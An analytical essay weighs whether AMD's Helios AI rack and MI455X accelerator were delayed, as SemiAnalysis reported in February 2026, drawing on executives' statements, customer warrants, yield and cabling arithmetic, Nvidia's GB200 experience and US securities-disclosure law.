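A hot plate does no calculations and sends no data, so it cannot reveal a faulty memory stack, a firmware crash or a signal that is too weak when it reaches the far end of a cable. It also contains none of the silicon that has to be made and joined at TSMC, so it cannot show how many MI455X packages will pass their tests there. Huang's teams could not use dummy parts to check for trouble with N2, the explanation that Zuhair attributed to Dylan Patel.

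Working chips remove some of these limits, and Su had said on 3 February that AMD was testing silicon as well as racks. But a small number of good racks is poor evidence about a large number. Suppose that the first ten, which hold 180 compute trays, come out without a single faulty tray. A common statistical rule says that after a run with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of units tested, at 95 per cent confidence:

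- 3 ÷ 180 = about 1.7 per cent of trays
- 1 − 0.983¹⁸ = about 27 per cent of racks with at least one faulty tray among their 18

So a factory could build ten perfect racks and then find that one in four of the next several hundred needed repair. Conditions also change as output rises, since experienced engineers can oversee every early unit, but volume production needs more workers, faster assembly and parts from many more batches.

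AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, described a similar pattern on the February results call. She said profit margins tend to be lower at the start of a new generation's ramp and rise as the company reaches scale and improves yields and testing. She was talking about AMD's accelerators in general and didn't suggest any special trouble with the MI455X. Still, her remark means AMD expected to keep solving production problems after the ramp began, when Huang's rehearsals would be over.

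### What the executives knew and what they stood to lose

Su, Norrod and Huang were in a far better position than SemiAnalysis to know the state of the project in February. They could see test results from their own laboratories, ask TSMC about yield and compare every supplier's delivery dates, so they would have known if the schedule had already slipped by two quarters.

AMD also had more to lose than usual from admitting a delay, or from letting a rumour of one spread. Su was telling investors to expect tens of billions of dollars in AI revenue in 2027, beginning with Helios. A customer who feared a delay could give more of its order to Nvidia. That option looked better in February because the investment bank Evercore thought Nvidia's Vera Rubin might arrive three to six months early, according to Tom's Hardware.

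Lying would also have been risky, because companies can be held legally responsible for what they tell investors and anyone could check the promise within eleven months. Norrod could have repeated only that AMD was on track, as Elangovan had. He added "in high volume", which made his claim much easier to disprove later, and people who know that a product is late seldom do that.

AMD's case is more likely to suffer from sincere overconfidence than from deceit. In February its managers could point to first silicon, a finished thermal design and good early tests, but customers had not yet qualified complete racks and no factory had built them in quantity. Norrod, like SemiAnalysis, was forecasting those later stages, and AMD had never shipped this kind of machine. Killian was inclined to believe Elangovan but had the same reservation, noting that Helios would put more than a hundred processors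 into one system. Nvidia knew more than anyone about selling AI chips, yet by Moore's account it had trouble at this step a year earlier.

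## Which dates and quantities the two sides disagree about

Patel and colleagues blamed "manufacturing delays" but did not say which date AMD was going to miss. AMD had by then announced several dates, some for a first shipment and others for the start of an installation or for general availability, and hardly any came with a quantity.

### What AMD had promised

AMD (2025) "previewed" Helios at its Advancing AI event on 12 June, but its press release gave neither a shipping date nor a volume. ITPro's *AMD chief exec Lisa Su says its new Helios AI rack is a 'game changer'* reported that Helios would ship in 2026 and quoted AMD executive Andrew Dieckmann comparing it with the best racks that competitors would offer that year.

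The first customer agreement narrowed this to half a year. On 6 October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its accelerators over several generations. Deployment of the first gigawatt, using MI450 chips, was "set to begin" in the second half of 2026. Companies measure orders of this size by the electricity the machines need. Suppose that a Helios rack takes 250 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking (a round number chosen for illustration). One gigawatt is then:

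- 1,000,000 ÷ 250 = 4,000 racks
- 4,000 × 72 = 288,000 accelerators

AMD promised only a start, so installing the first few of those 4,000 racks on 31 December would be enough to keep its promise. Some of the press reported a much bigger promise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* described the whole first gigawatt as "scheduled to be delivered in the second half of 2026". Readers who believed this would have considered 3,000 racks by New Year a delay. OpenAI seems to have expected a slower build-up, since AMD reported in July 2026 that OpenAI would bring Helios online from the fourth quarter and accelerate throughout 2027.

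Oracle's order came closest to a promise of volume. On 14 October AMD (2025) and Oracle announced an initial deployment of 50,000 MI450-series chips in Helios racks, starting in the third quarter of 2026 and "expanding in 2027 and beyond". Those chips would fill about 695 racks. The companies set no date for finishing the initial deployment, though the natural reading is that Oracle would install most of the chips before the expansion began. They also attached a disclaimer that the outline of Oracle's plans was "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality".

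In November, AMD's executives discussed volume and timing separately. On the results call of 4 November, Lisa Su said AMD was working with customers and server makers to enable "large-scale deployments next year", according to CRN's *AMD Notes 'Sharp' Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. She didn't specify how many or in which quarter. At its investor day a week later, AMD set a third-quarter target for "availability", which could mean anything from taking orders to having racks ready for delivery. In the results announcement, AMD (2025) listed manufacturing yields and late or insufficient supplies among the risks to its forecasts. It had used the same wording in June, so the warning isn't a sign of trouble with Helios.

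AMD made the last of these commitments on 24 February 2026, eight days after SemiAnalysis's article. AMD and Meta announced an agreement for up to 6 gigawatts, with shipments for the first gigawatt to begin in the second half of the year. AMD could have softened its date after the article, but repeated it in writing. However, Meta's racks were to contain a custom chip. Shan and colleagues later reported that most of Meta's orders were for a cut-down MI455X with four compute dies instead of eight and six stacks of memory instead of twelve. A Helios rack full of these chips would count towards AMD's promise to Meta, but it is arguably not the "MI455X UALoE72" in SemiAnalysis's forecast.

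Taken literally, SemiAnalysis's forecast was compatible with the starting dates AMD gave for OpenAI and Meta, because low-volume production in late 2026 would supply the first racks. The forecast conflicted with Su's "large-scale deployments", and probably with Oracle's plan, since 695 racks would be a lot for a factory still correcting its process.

### The warrants, and what a slip would cost

AMD gave OpenAI and Meta an unusual reason to care about its schedule. Each received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The terms are nearly identical in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) for OpenAI and *Form 8-K* (2026) for Meta. Fortune (2026) put Meta's warrant at about a tenth of AMD. All 160 million shares would cost a customer $1.6 million and would be worth $96 billion at $600 a share.

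The customer earns the shares in stages, a process known as vesting, and several conditions apply:

- **Purchases.** The first batch vests after AMD has delivered the first gigawatt to OpenAI, or shipped the first gigawatt to Meta. The last batch requires the customer to have bought all six.
- **AMD's share price.** It has to reach a series of targets that rises to $600 for the last batch. The shares closed at $196.60 on 23 February 2026, according to Fintool, so they had to triple.
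- **Other milestones.** The customer must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use the shares it has earned.
- **Time.** OpenAI's warrant expires on 5 October 2030 and Meta's on 23 February 2031.

AMD blacked out OpenAI's vesting schedule in the public filing, so outsiders don't know how many shares come with each gigawatt.

Shan and colleagues described the warrants as a rebate of close to 105 per cent, if AMD's shares reach $600 and the customer buys enough. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat theirs as a sales discount for tax purposes, which supports the description. If the 105 per cent refers to the price of all six gigawatts, it also gives a rough price for one:

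- $96 billion ÷ 1.05 = about $91 billion for six gigawatts
- $91 billion ÷ 6 = about $15 billion per gigawatt

That fits Su's remark that each gigawatt is worth "double-digit billions", reported by the Financial Times and repeated in Entrepreneur India's *Meta Partners with AMD To Deploy 6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026).

For AMD, a slip of two or three quarters would mainly postpone revenue. Moving one gigawatt from one year to the next would postpone about $15 billion, more than the whole company's revenue of $9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The loss to AMD's 2026 results would have been much smaller, because no reasonable forecast included a full gigawatt that year. The more serious danger was to later orders. OpenAI and Meta each committed to buy only the first gigawatt, and the filings show no such obligation for the other ten gigawatts.

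OpenAI would have less time to earn its shares. To buy six gigawatts before the warrant expires, it would need an average pace of:

- 118 megawatts a month over 51 months, starting in July 2026
- 125 megawatts a month over 48 months, starting in October 2026
- 143 megawatts a month over 42 months, starting in April 2027

A delay of two quarters, from October to April, raises the required pace by 14 per cent, and a delay of three quarters by 21 per cent. OpenAI could probably make that up with later generations of chips. Meta's warrant runs more than four months longer, so Meta would have slightly more time. A lasting fall in AMD's share price would be harder for both companies to overcome, because they could buy all six gigawatts and still miss the price targets. If a building were ready before its racks arrived, they would also have to pay for it while it stood empty or fill it with another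 company's machines.

Oracle's announcement mentions no warrant. Oracle planned to offer the first large cluster of these chips that the public could rent, so it would lose rental income and some of its lead over other cloud companies if the chips were delayed.

Their warrants mean OpenAI and Meta gain when AMD's shares rise, so their public confidence in the schedule is weaker evidence than the same confidence from a buyer with no stake in AMD.

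AMD published the second half of 2026 as a forecast, not as a contractual deadline. Its summaries of the two agreements in the filings give no delivery date, and it did not attach the purchase agreement with OpenAI. The dates appear in the press releases, where AMD labelled them forward-looking statements. US law partly shields companies from lawsuits over such statements if the forecast turns out wrong, but not over false statements about present facts. The Next Platform argued that a delay of this size would have been material to investors, and that AMD would have been in trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission if the delay had existed on 3 February and AMD had not disclosed it.

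### The February statements side by side

The table compares the three dated parts of SemiAnalysis's sentence with what AMD's executives said that month. In the table, "by Q2 2027" means "not before the second quarter", which is the usual reading.

| Speaker | Product | Stage | Date given | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su, 3 February | Chip (MI450 series) | Launch, start of production and revenue | Second half of 2026, with revenue from the third quarter and "significant volume" in the fourth | No revenue from the chip in the third quarter, or very little in the fourth |
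| Patel and colleagues, 16 February | Rack | Engineering samples and low-volume production | Second half of 2026 | No racks at all by 31 December 2026 |
| Patel and colleagues, 16 February | Rack | Mass production ramp | Second quarter of 2027 | Factories turning out racks in large numbers before 1 April 2027, or still not doing so by 30 June |
| Patel and colleagues, 16 February | Rack | First production tokens | Second quarter of 2027 | One Helios rack serving real users before 1 April 2027, or none by 30 June |
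| Elangovan, mid-February | Chip (MI455X) | "Shipments" | Second half of 2026 | No MI455X shipments between July and December 2026 |
| Norrod, mid-February | Rack | Ramp "in high volume" | Second half of 2026 | Only small numbers of racks by 31 December 2026 |
| AMD and Meta, 24 February | Rack with Meta's custom chip | First shipments | Second half of 2026 | No shipments to Meta between July and December 2026 |

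Tom's Hardware presented Elangovan's "On target for 2H 2026" as a denial of SemiAnalysis's report, and he clearly meant it as one, but SemiAnalysis also expected the first units in the second half of 2026. He contradicted SemiAnalysis only if he meant that AMD would be mass-producing Helios by December. He never wrote that, and in the longer post that Killian quoted, he mentioned "shipments" but not volume.

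AMD's Forrest Norrod contradicted SemiAnalysis's timeline by promising the Helios rack's ramp for a period that ends three months before SemiAnalysis's begins. AMD gave more precise dates in July, when, according to Converge Digest, it scheduled the first Helios shipments for the end of the third quarter and the ramp for the fourth.

Norrod and SemiAnalysis could both be wrong. If the ramp began in February 2027, it would be a month or two later than Norrod said and earlier than SemiAnalysis predicted by about the same amount.

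Both sides could also claim to be right, because neither put a number on volume. If AMD had shipped 700 racks by New Year, Norrod could point out that this was more than 50,000 accelerators, enough for Oracle's entire initial deployment. SemiAnalysis could reply that it was less than a fifth of the roughly 3,600 racks implied by the consensus forecast for 2026. A total of 100 racks would not be "high volume" in any ordinary sense. Oracle's 695 seem a fair minimum, since AMD itself had announced that order four months before Norrod spoke.

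AMD's executives did not address the forecast about production tokens in the statements above. This forecast is the easiest part of SemiAnalysis's sentence to disprove, because the two sides would not have to agree about volume. One customer running one rack for paying users in March 2027 would disprove it, although outsiders would have to hear about it.

### Fifty racks in December and 2,000 in May

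Suppose a company in AMD's position ships 50 racks in December 2026, none for the next four months, and 2,000 in May 2027. The first delivery contains 3,600 accelerators and the second contains 144,000.

Elangovan would be right, because the chips shipped in the second half of 2026. Norrod would be wrong, because the December racks are 2.4 per cent of the total. His only defence would be that a ramp "in high volume" had begun with the first 50. SemiAnalysis would be right about low-volume production in 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027, but its forecast about tokens would be wrong if one of the first customers had a December rack answering users' questions by March.

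AMD would have kept its promise to OpenAI if at least one of the December racks was installed there before the new year, and its promise to Meta if at least one had shipped to Meta by then. It would still have missed the third-quarter target from its investor day and the third-quarter start for Oracle. AMD could therefore be "on target for 2H 2026" and also a quarter late by its own earlier dates.

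Su's forecast is harder to judge because she was talking about revenue from chips. The consensus forecast of $7.2 billion for 258,000 chips implies a price of about $28,000 each. At that price, the December racks contain about $100 million of accelerators, or around 2 per cent of AMD's data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Few investors would call that significant. But AMD records the revenue when it ships chips to the rack builder. If it had shipped half of the chips for the May racks by the end of December, it would have recorded another $2 billion. Su would then be right about the fourth quarter even though customers had received only 50 racks.

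Shipping dates alone would not show why the 2,000 racks came in May. SemiAnalysis blamed manufacturing, but it could have named the right quarter and still been wrong about the cause, because the customers' buildings might not have been ready any earlier.

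## Whether the chip or the rack was hard to manufacture

In February, SemiAnalysis blamed "manufacturing delays" without saying what was hard to manufacture. The problem could have been at TSMC, which makes and packages the MI455X, or in the factories that assemble Helios racks. AMD was attempting something new in both places. The evidence since February points mostly to the rack, although the rack's best-described problem, a weak electrical signal, probably starts inside the chip.

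### What could spoil an MI455X

Tiny defects on a silicon wafer ruin some of the dies cut from it, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. Engineers often estimate the share of good dies as e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

A new process such as N2 usually starts with more defects than an established one. AMD limited the risk by using N2 only for the compute dies. Four of them lie on each of the two base dies, and a base die can't be larger than a lithography mask can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Each compute die can therefore cover at most about 215 square millimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

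- Compute die of 2.15 square centimetres: e^(−0.215) = 81 per cent good
- Largest die the mask allows, 8.58 square centimetres: e^(−0.858) = 42 per cent good

If N2 had three times as many defects, only 52 per cent of the compute dies would be good. AMD would then need about 50 per cent more wafers to make the same number of chips, and TSMC might not have them to spare.

AMD also designed the chip to tolerate some defects. Cozma and colleagues report that each compute die has 34 processing units, of which AMD switches off two, so it can still sell a die with a broken unit or two. If each unit had a 2 per cent chance of being faulty, all 34 would work on only half of the dies. With one spare in each half of the die, as the layout suggests, 91 per cent of the dies would be usable. Spares don't help when a defect is in circuits that all the units share.

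TSMC makes the base dies on its older 3-nanometre process, but they are very large. According to Shan and colleagues, the edge facing the memory is 32 millimetres long, compared with 29 on the MI300X, because AMD wanted to fit three memory stacks along it. The mask can expose at most 33 millimetres. Much of a base die is cache memory, where designers normally include spare rows, so a defect there is often harmless.

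TSMC attaches the compute dies to the base dies by hybrid bonding, in which copper pads on the two surfaces fuse without solder. This allows far more connections in the same space, but both surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean. A speck of dust can hold them apart over an area much wider than itself, and the bond can't be undone. But AMD had already used the technique in earlier accelerators, and Shan and colleagues wrote that AMD was still the only company to have adopted TSMC's version.

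The complete package is 5.5 times the size of a full mask exposure, or about 4,700 square millimetres. Shan and colleagues called it the largest CoWoS-L module on the market. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for fewer than fifteen packages that size. Large packages also tend to bend, because silicon, copper and plastic expand by different amounts when heated. For the same curvature, a package with twice the area bows twice as far, and some joints near its edges may crack or fail to form.

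The silicon bridges between the dies are another risk if, as Shan and colleagues believe, they contain active circuits. Earlier CoWoS-L bridges held only wires and capacitors. Such circuits refresh a signal partway across the bridge, so the dies above can have smaller transmitters and use more of their area for computing. But the circuits also give each bridge more ways to fail.

The last major component is HBM4 memory. A standard MI455X has twelve stacks of twelve memory dies, so each package depends on 144 dies. According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft had already stopped buying AMD's accelerators after the MI300X because Samsung's memory was unreliable and AMD's software was poor.

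AMD asked less of its memory suppliers than Nvidia did, at least on speed. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, and dividing by eight converts gigabits to gigabytes:

- MI455X: 12 × 2,048 × 7.6 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = about 23,300 gigabytes per second
- Nvidia's Rubin: 8 × 2,048 × 10.7 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = about 21,900 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's memory has to run about 40 per cent faster per connection than AMD's to reach a slightly lower total bandwidth. Memory makers sort their stacks by speed, so AMD can use some that are too slow for Nvidia. But AMD needs 50 per cent more stacks per chip. One Helios rack needs 864, and the 258,000 chips in the consensus forecast for 2026 would need about 3.1 million.

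TSMC and its partners also have to join all these parts. Counting eight compute dies, two base dies, two input-output dies and twelve memory stacks, a package has 24 main pieces. Suppose that every piece is good beforehand and that each joins successfully 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

- 0.99²⁴ = 79 per cent of packages good
- 258,000 ÷ 0.79 = about 327,000 packages needed to deliver 258,000

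With a yield of 99.5 per cent per piece, 89 per cent of the packages would be good. A small drop in the yield of one process can therefore lose AMD tens of thousands of chips. That loss would leave AMD short of accelerators, but it wouldn't make the racks harder to build, because AMD would discard the bad packages first.

### Evidence that the silicon was ready

By July 2026, the firm that had reported the delay was praising the chip. Shan and colleagues wrote that "AMD has done it again on silicon engineering" and considered the MI455X the most advanced chip to come out of any factory. They did not include chip yield among the two major risks they saw to AMD's success.

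In June 2025, AMD advertised 19.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the chip, or about 6.4 gigabits per second for each connection. The chip launched with 23.3 terabytes per second. The increase is another encouraging sign, because a company that can't get enough functioning memory usually lowers its target speed.

Memory supply apparently forced one change to the MI455X. Earlier plans gave each chip up to a terabyte of LPDDR, a slower and cheaper kind of memory, alongside its HBM4. AMD had dropped the LPDDR by the launch, and Shan and colleagues think this was because of a shortage. Dropping it meant AMD no longer had to wait for a scarce part.

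The claim about N2 that Zuhair attributed to Dylan Patel is hard to reconcile with AMD's other 2-nanometre product, the Venice server CPU, which was in production by early August. N2 was evidently good enough for a commercial product, but Venice is a different design, and a process can suit one chip better than another.

AMD shipped the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, which would also have been very hard with a serious yield problem. Kovar reports that an analyst on the November results call asked whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components. Su replied that AMD was working with its partners to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory. Her answer suggests that parts were scarce, but strong demand for a product can also cause a shortage of parts.

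None of this rules out a problem with the chip in February. Shan and colleagues were praising the design and gave no yield figures. TSMC could have had trouble with an early batch and solved it by the summer, as the memory makers did with the faster HBM4 that Nvidia had ordered. But such a short-lived problem would not explain why SemiAnalysis was still describing a slow ramp in July, when the chip was apparently in good order.

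### Weak signals and 550 retimers

The rack problems that SemiAnalysis described in July were electrical and mechanical, and were unrelated to the overheating that The Next Platform (2026) had heard rumours about in February.

Signals between the accelerators and the switches travel through copper. Each signal leaves an MI455X, passes through a connector at the back of the compute tray and runs along a cable at the back of the rack. It then enters a switch tray through a second connector and follows another cable to the switch chip. Each tray is 48 millimetres high, and the top compute tray and the lowest switch tray are 14 tray heights apart, or about 67 centimetres, not counting sideways distance or the wiring inside the trays.

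That is a long way for a signal at this speed. Each lane carries about 200 gigabits per second, or 212 with overhead. Ethernet at this rate uses four voltage levels to send two bits in each symbol, so the voltage can change 106 billion times per second. Each symbol lasts less than ten trillionths of a second and occupies roughly two millimetres of cable. Copper weakens the fastest changes most, which blurs neighbouring symbols together. By the end of the path, the receiver may be unable to tell the four levels apart.

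Circuits called SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) send and receive these signals, and good ones can correct a lot of blurring. Shan and colleagues think AMD's SerDes is weak compared with Nvidia's, which works without any help along the backplane, the bundle of cables at the back of the rack. Distance doesn't seem to be AMD's problem, because Helios has six switch trays where Nvidia's GB300 rack has nine, and its signals travel a shorter distance.

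AMD's SerDes is on the MI455X's input-output dies, so a chip can pass every factory test and still send a signal that is too weak for the rack. Better yield at TSMC would not fix this. AMD could redesign the input-output die, which would take months, or add a component along the signal path to restore the signal.

It chose to add retimers. A retimer reads the incoming bits while they are still legible and transmits them again as a clean signal. Broadcom supplies the ones for Helios, which sit in the switch trays. Shan and colleagues wrote that up to 85 per cent of the backplane needs them, and that a rack requires more than 550. The numbers fit together as follows:

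- 72 accelerators × 72 lanes = 5,184 lanes
- 5,184 lanes × 2 directions = 10,368 pairs of wires
- 85 per cent of 5,184 = about 4,406 lanes
- 4,406 ÷ 8 lanes per retimer = about 551 retimers

AMD's white paper supports the first line with figures from the switch end of the cables: twelve switches, 216 links to each and two lanes per link. Shan and colleagues didn't say how many lanes each retimer handles. Eight is an inference, based on it being the only whole number that comes close to matching their total.

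They were less clear about which racks the 85 per cent applies to. Their summary gave "up to" 85 per cent for Helios in general, but later in the article they gave about 85 per cent specifically for Meta's version. Meta's rack has six switches of 51.2 terabits per second, a quarter of the standard rack's switching capacity. That is enough for 1,536 lanes at 200 gigabits per second, and retiming 85 per cent of them would take about 160 retimers. The figure of 550 retimers must therefore describe the standard rack, where the share of lanes that are retimed may be anything up to 85 per cent.

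Retimers add to a rack's cost and power use. They also take time to set up, because each has to compensate for its particular cable and connectors. Shan and colleagues expected the tuning to be "a very tedious task". Software does most of the tuning automatically, but it can fail on a difficult lane. If 1 per cent of the retimed lanes each needed ten minutes of an engineer's attention, a rack would take more than seven hours, and Oracle's 695 racks would take about 5,100 hours.

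Those racks would also need about 382,000 retimers. Broadcom makes the retimers as well as the switches, and in July it was the only outside supplier shipping a switch fast enough for Helios. A shortage at Broadcom could therefore stop production of the racks.

AMD may have added the retimers late. Shan and colleagues described them while reviewing what had changed or become clearer since AMD presented Helios in June 2025. AMD could simulate the signal before it had any chips, but it could only measure it properly with working silicon, which it was testing by early February 2026. If the measurements were worse than the simulations, AMD would have had to redesign the switch trays, find more power and cooling for them, and order retimers in large numbers. Suppliers would have noticed these changes in the weeks before SemiAnalysis's February article. AMD has not confirmed this sequence, and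 it could have planned for retimers much earlier, but a late redesign would explain a "manufacturing delay" better than a failure of N2 does.

### Thousands of cables

The trays contain many cables of their own, called flyover cables because they carry signals above the circuit board instead of through it. A signal loses less strength in a cable than in a board's copper tracks, so flyover cables are attractive at high speeds, but someone has to fit them.

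Shan and colleagues counted up to twelve Molex cables in each compute tray, or up to 216 in a rack. These cables connect the tray's four accelerators to their network cards. They share a tray less than five centimetres high with the liquid-cooling tubes and the power cables. A worker who pinches a Molex cable or doesn't plug it in fully may create a fault that appears only when the machine is running.

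The switch trays are much more crowded. Shan and colleagues gave a figure of 1,728 cables between the backplane connectors and the switch chips. This matches the number of wire pairs in a single switch tray:

- 2 switches × 432 lanes × 2 directions = 1,728 pairs per tray
- 1,728 × 6 trays = 10,368 pairs per rack

With so many connections, each one has to be almost perfect. The table shows how often a tray or a rack would have no faults, assuming that faults occur independently. The success rates are invented for illustration.

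| Success rate per wire pair | Switch trays right first time | Racks with all six trays right first time | Average faults per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 18 per cent | 0.003 per cent | 10.4 |
| 99.99 per cent | 84 per cent | 35 per cent | 1.0 |
| 99.999 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.1 |

At 99.9 per cent, which sounds excellent, the factory would almost never build a rack without a fault. It could still repair them. The rate of production would then depend on how quickly workers find and fix about ten bad connections per rack. Suppose that each takes half a day and that the factory has 20 repair teams. For Oracle's 695 racks:

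- At 99.9 per cent: 695 × 10.4 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = about 180 working days
- At 99.99 per cent: 695 × 1.0 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = about 18 working days

Those two results differ by more than two quarters, roughly the delay that SemiAnalysis predicted. A fault in one connection out of a thousand could set a rack maker back that long, even if every chip and cable arrived on schedule.

Real faults are not independent, because a bad batch of cables or a badly trained worker produces many at once, and one damaged connector can affect up to 108 pairs in a switch tray. For the same average number of faults, this clustering leaves more racks with none, and a single repair may fix dozens. The real figures would therefore be better than those in the table, by an amount that depends on the factory.

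AMD also designed the rack to reduce assembly errors. According to AMD, the copper cables at the back come in ready-made cartridges, and the trays plug into them as they slide into place, so nobody has to connect thousands of wires by hand. The factory can test a cartridge or a tray separately and swap it if it fails, without taking the rest of the rack apart. The flyover cables inside the trays still have to be installed when the trays are built.

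Shan and colleagues also reported "backplane reliability challenges", but they didn't say what was failing. The connectors are one possibility. A rack has 72 large connectors on the accelerator side, with 144 pairs each, and 96 on the switch side, with 108 pairs each. Every pair of wires passes through a connector on each side, and a worker can't see the contacts meet. A slightly bent contact may work in the factory but later cause a link to drop out from time to time. Bad cables, poorly tuned retimers or the weak SerDes itself could cause the same symptom.

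These parts cost very little compared with the accelerators they can delay. Shan and colleagues estimate that the backplane costs $44,352 per rack and the flyover cables $24,576, about $69,000 together. The 72 accelerators in the same rack cost about $2 million at the price implied by the consensus forecast, $28,000 each.

SemiAnalysis's account of the cables is credible because the design is public and the difficulties follow from it. Its claim that production was slow is harder to check because it depends on what suppliers told the firm, and Shan and colleagues gave no number of racks built or rejected.

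### Whether UALink was to blame

The UALink explanation that Tom's Hardware raised in February is based on matching dates. UALink platforms were due in 2027, the same year SemiAnalysis expected Helios to ramp up.

But AMD had chosen Ethernet switches because UALink switches were late, as Chen and colleagues explained in 2025. Late UALink switches could therefore hardly cause a new delay to the same racks in 2026.

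The first racks include one kind of UALink. Inside each compute tray, the accelerators can reach their network cards over 128-gigabit UALink lanes that run through the Molex cables. If that connection had failed, AMD could have used PCIe, an established standard for connecting parts of a computer, which its white paper lists as an option for the cards. Sixteen PCIe lanes at 64 gigabits per second carry as much data as eight UALink lanes at 128. Each accelerator would be limited to two network cards instead of three, but Shan and colleagues expected most customers to install only two. AMD might have had to change the tray's wiring, but it wouldn't have needed to wait for another company's chip.

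The lack of a UALink switch could have contributed indirectly. A company that designs both ends of a link can adjust them to suit each other, but AMD had to use a general-purpose Broadcom switch that neither it nor a partner had designed for this rack. Helios uses only 432 of each switch's 512 lanes. When a link fails, engineers from AMD, Broadcom and the assembler may have to work out together whose part is at fault.

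A native UALink switch probably would not have fixed the weak signal, because AMD's SerDes would still have been at one end of the cable and the data would still have crossed the same backplane at a similar speed. AMD would also have had to buy the switch from another company. Waiting for it would have delayed the first racks and might not have made them easier to build.

### What happened with Nvidia's GB200

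According to Shan and colleagues, AMD borrowed much of the Helios design from Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, including the flyover cables that had made those racks difficult to manufacture. Nvidia then removed the cables from the trays of its next system, Vera Rubin. By the time Nvidia announced this, AMD's design was too far along to make the same change.

Shan and colleagues, the main source for this history, give two explanations for Nvidia's move away from cables. In one passage, they say the manufacturing difficulties drove the change. In another, they say Nvidia had "flip flopped" between cables and circuit boards, and preferred boards because they improve airflow and make repairs easier. Both reasons may be true. Joe Moore's question to Su in February, about a competitor's trouble with racks, gives the history some independent support.

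Nvidia's difficulty producing this kind of rack makes SemiAnalysis's forecast more believable, because Nvidia had more money, more experience and closer control of its parts than AMD. Nvidia also had an easier electrical problem, with a backplane that needed no retimers and a switch it had designed itself. That 28.8-terabit switch divides evenly among 72 accelerators, so none of its capacity is idle.

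AMD had some advantages as the second company to try. It could see what had gone wrong for Nvidia, its signals had a shorter distance to travel, and it had ZT Systems' engineers, who had rehearsed with stand-in parts.

It isn't obvious that AMD should have copied Nvidia's newer cableless design, even if it had known about it in time. A tray without cables sends its signals through a circuit board, where they lose more strength than they would in cables. Nvidia could tolerate that loss because its SerDes was good. AMD was already adding hundreds of retimers to a design with cables, and it might have needed more if it had removed the cables.

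Nvidia overcame its difficulties, and its racks were in service by February 2026. Its experience is good evidence that production of a rack like Helios will increase slowly at first, but it is not enough to predict whether the delay would be one month or six.

### AMD's response

AMD does not appear to have answered the July findings point by point. Its most relevant statement, *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026), came out two days before SemiAnalysis published the findings. In it, AMD acknowledged that links fail in any system of this size and explained how Helios handles those failures.

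Each accelerator connects to the network through 18 separate groups of links, spread over the switch trays. If one path fails, the system automatically reroutes the data and the work continues with a modest loss of speed. An accelerator loses 1/18 (about 6 per cent) of its bandwidth inside the rack if one group of links fails, 1/12 (about 8 per cent) if a whole switch fails, and 1/6 (about 17 per cent) if a switch tray fails.

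This answers the worry that one bad cable could stop a customer's work well enough, but it is less help to a factory trying to finish racks. A customer who pays about $2 million for the accelerators alone will normally expect every link to work on delivery, and a rack that ships with dead links has already lost some of its protection against later failures. A customer in a great hurry might accept one or two dead links, which would let AMD ship sooner.

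On 4 August, in the *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Su said the Helios ramp was "just starting at the end of Q3" and would be much more substantial in the fourth quarter. When outlining the schedule, she gave dates and described strong demand but did not mention cables or retimers.

Her dates weaken one reading of SemiAnalysis's article, that slow rack production meant a delay. AMD did not plan to ship the first racks until late in the third quarter, so a factory building them slowly in July could still have been on schedule. It would have fallen behind only if it could not speed up by the autumn.

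By early November, five customers had their first Helios racks running, according to Kovar's report of Su's remarks. The weak signals and the cables had evidently not prevented AMD from making a working rack. But engineers can spend days tuning and repairing each of the first few racks, which they can't do for thousands.

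## What AMD's investor statements and its share price show

In February 2026 investors could not inspect a Helios rack or ask TSMC about its yields, so they had to decide how far to trust AMD. The Next Platform argued that hiding a material delay would break US securities rules, so either there was no such delay when AMD reported its results on 3 February or one arose afterwards.

The argument is a fairly good test of AMD's honesty but a weaker test of the chip's schedule, because executives who make an honest mistake about a factory's progress have not committed fraud.

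### Whether AMD had to disclose a delay

The US Supreme Court defined materiality for this purpose in Basic v. Levinson (1988). A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. When an event may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

A slip to the second quarter of 2027 would have mattered a great deal. The consensus forecast for 2026 included $7.2 billion from MI400-series chips. AMD's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, gives the revenue to compare that with:

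- 7.2 ÷ 34.6 = 21 per cent of AMD's total revenue in 2025
- 7.2 ÷ 16.6 = 43 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025

Low-volume production would have saved part of the $7.2 billion, but losing even half of it would concern most investors.

It is harder to judge how likely AMD itself thought a delay was. The Next Platform's argument leaves out the possibility that the problem existed on 3 February but AMD did not yet expect it to change the date. For example, a supplier might have warned AMD in late January that some parts would be two months late, and AMD's managers might have thought they could make up the time. The supplier's staff might then have told an analyst that Helios was delayed, while AMD's own schedule stayed the same.

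A company also has no general duty to publish every material fact at once. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids false statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a company's statements misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the ban on omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with about 3 per cent sulphur, and a United Nations agency had capped sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5 per cent from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41 per cent and an investor sued.

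The Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing. They can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification.

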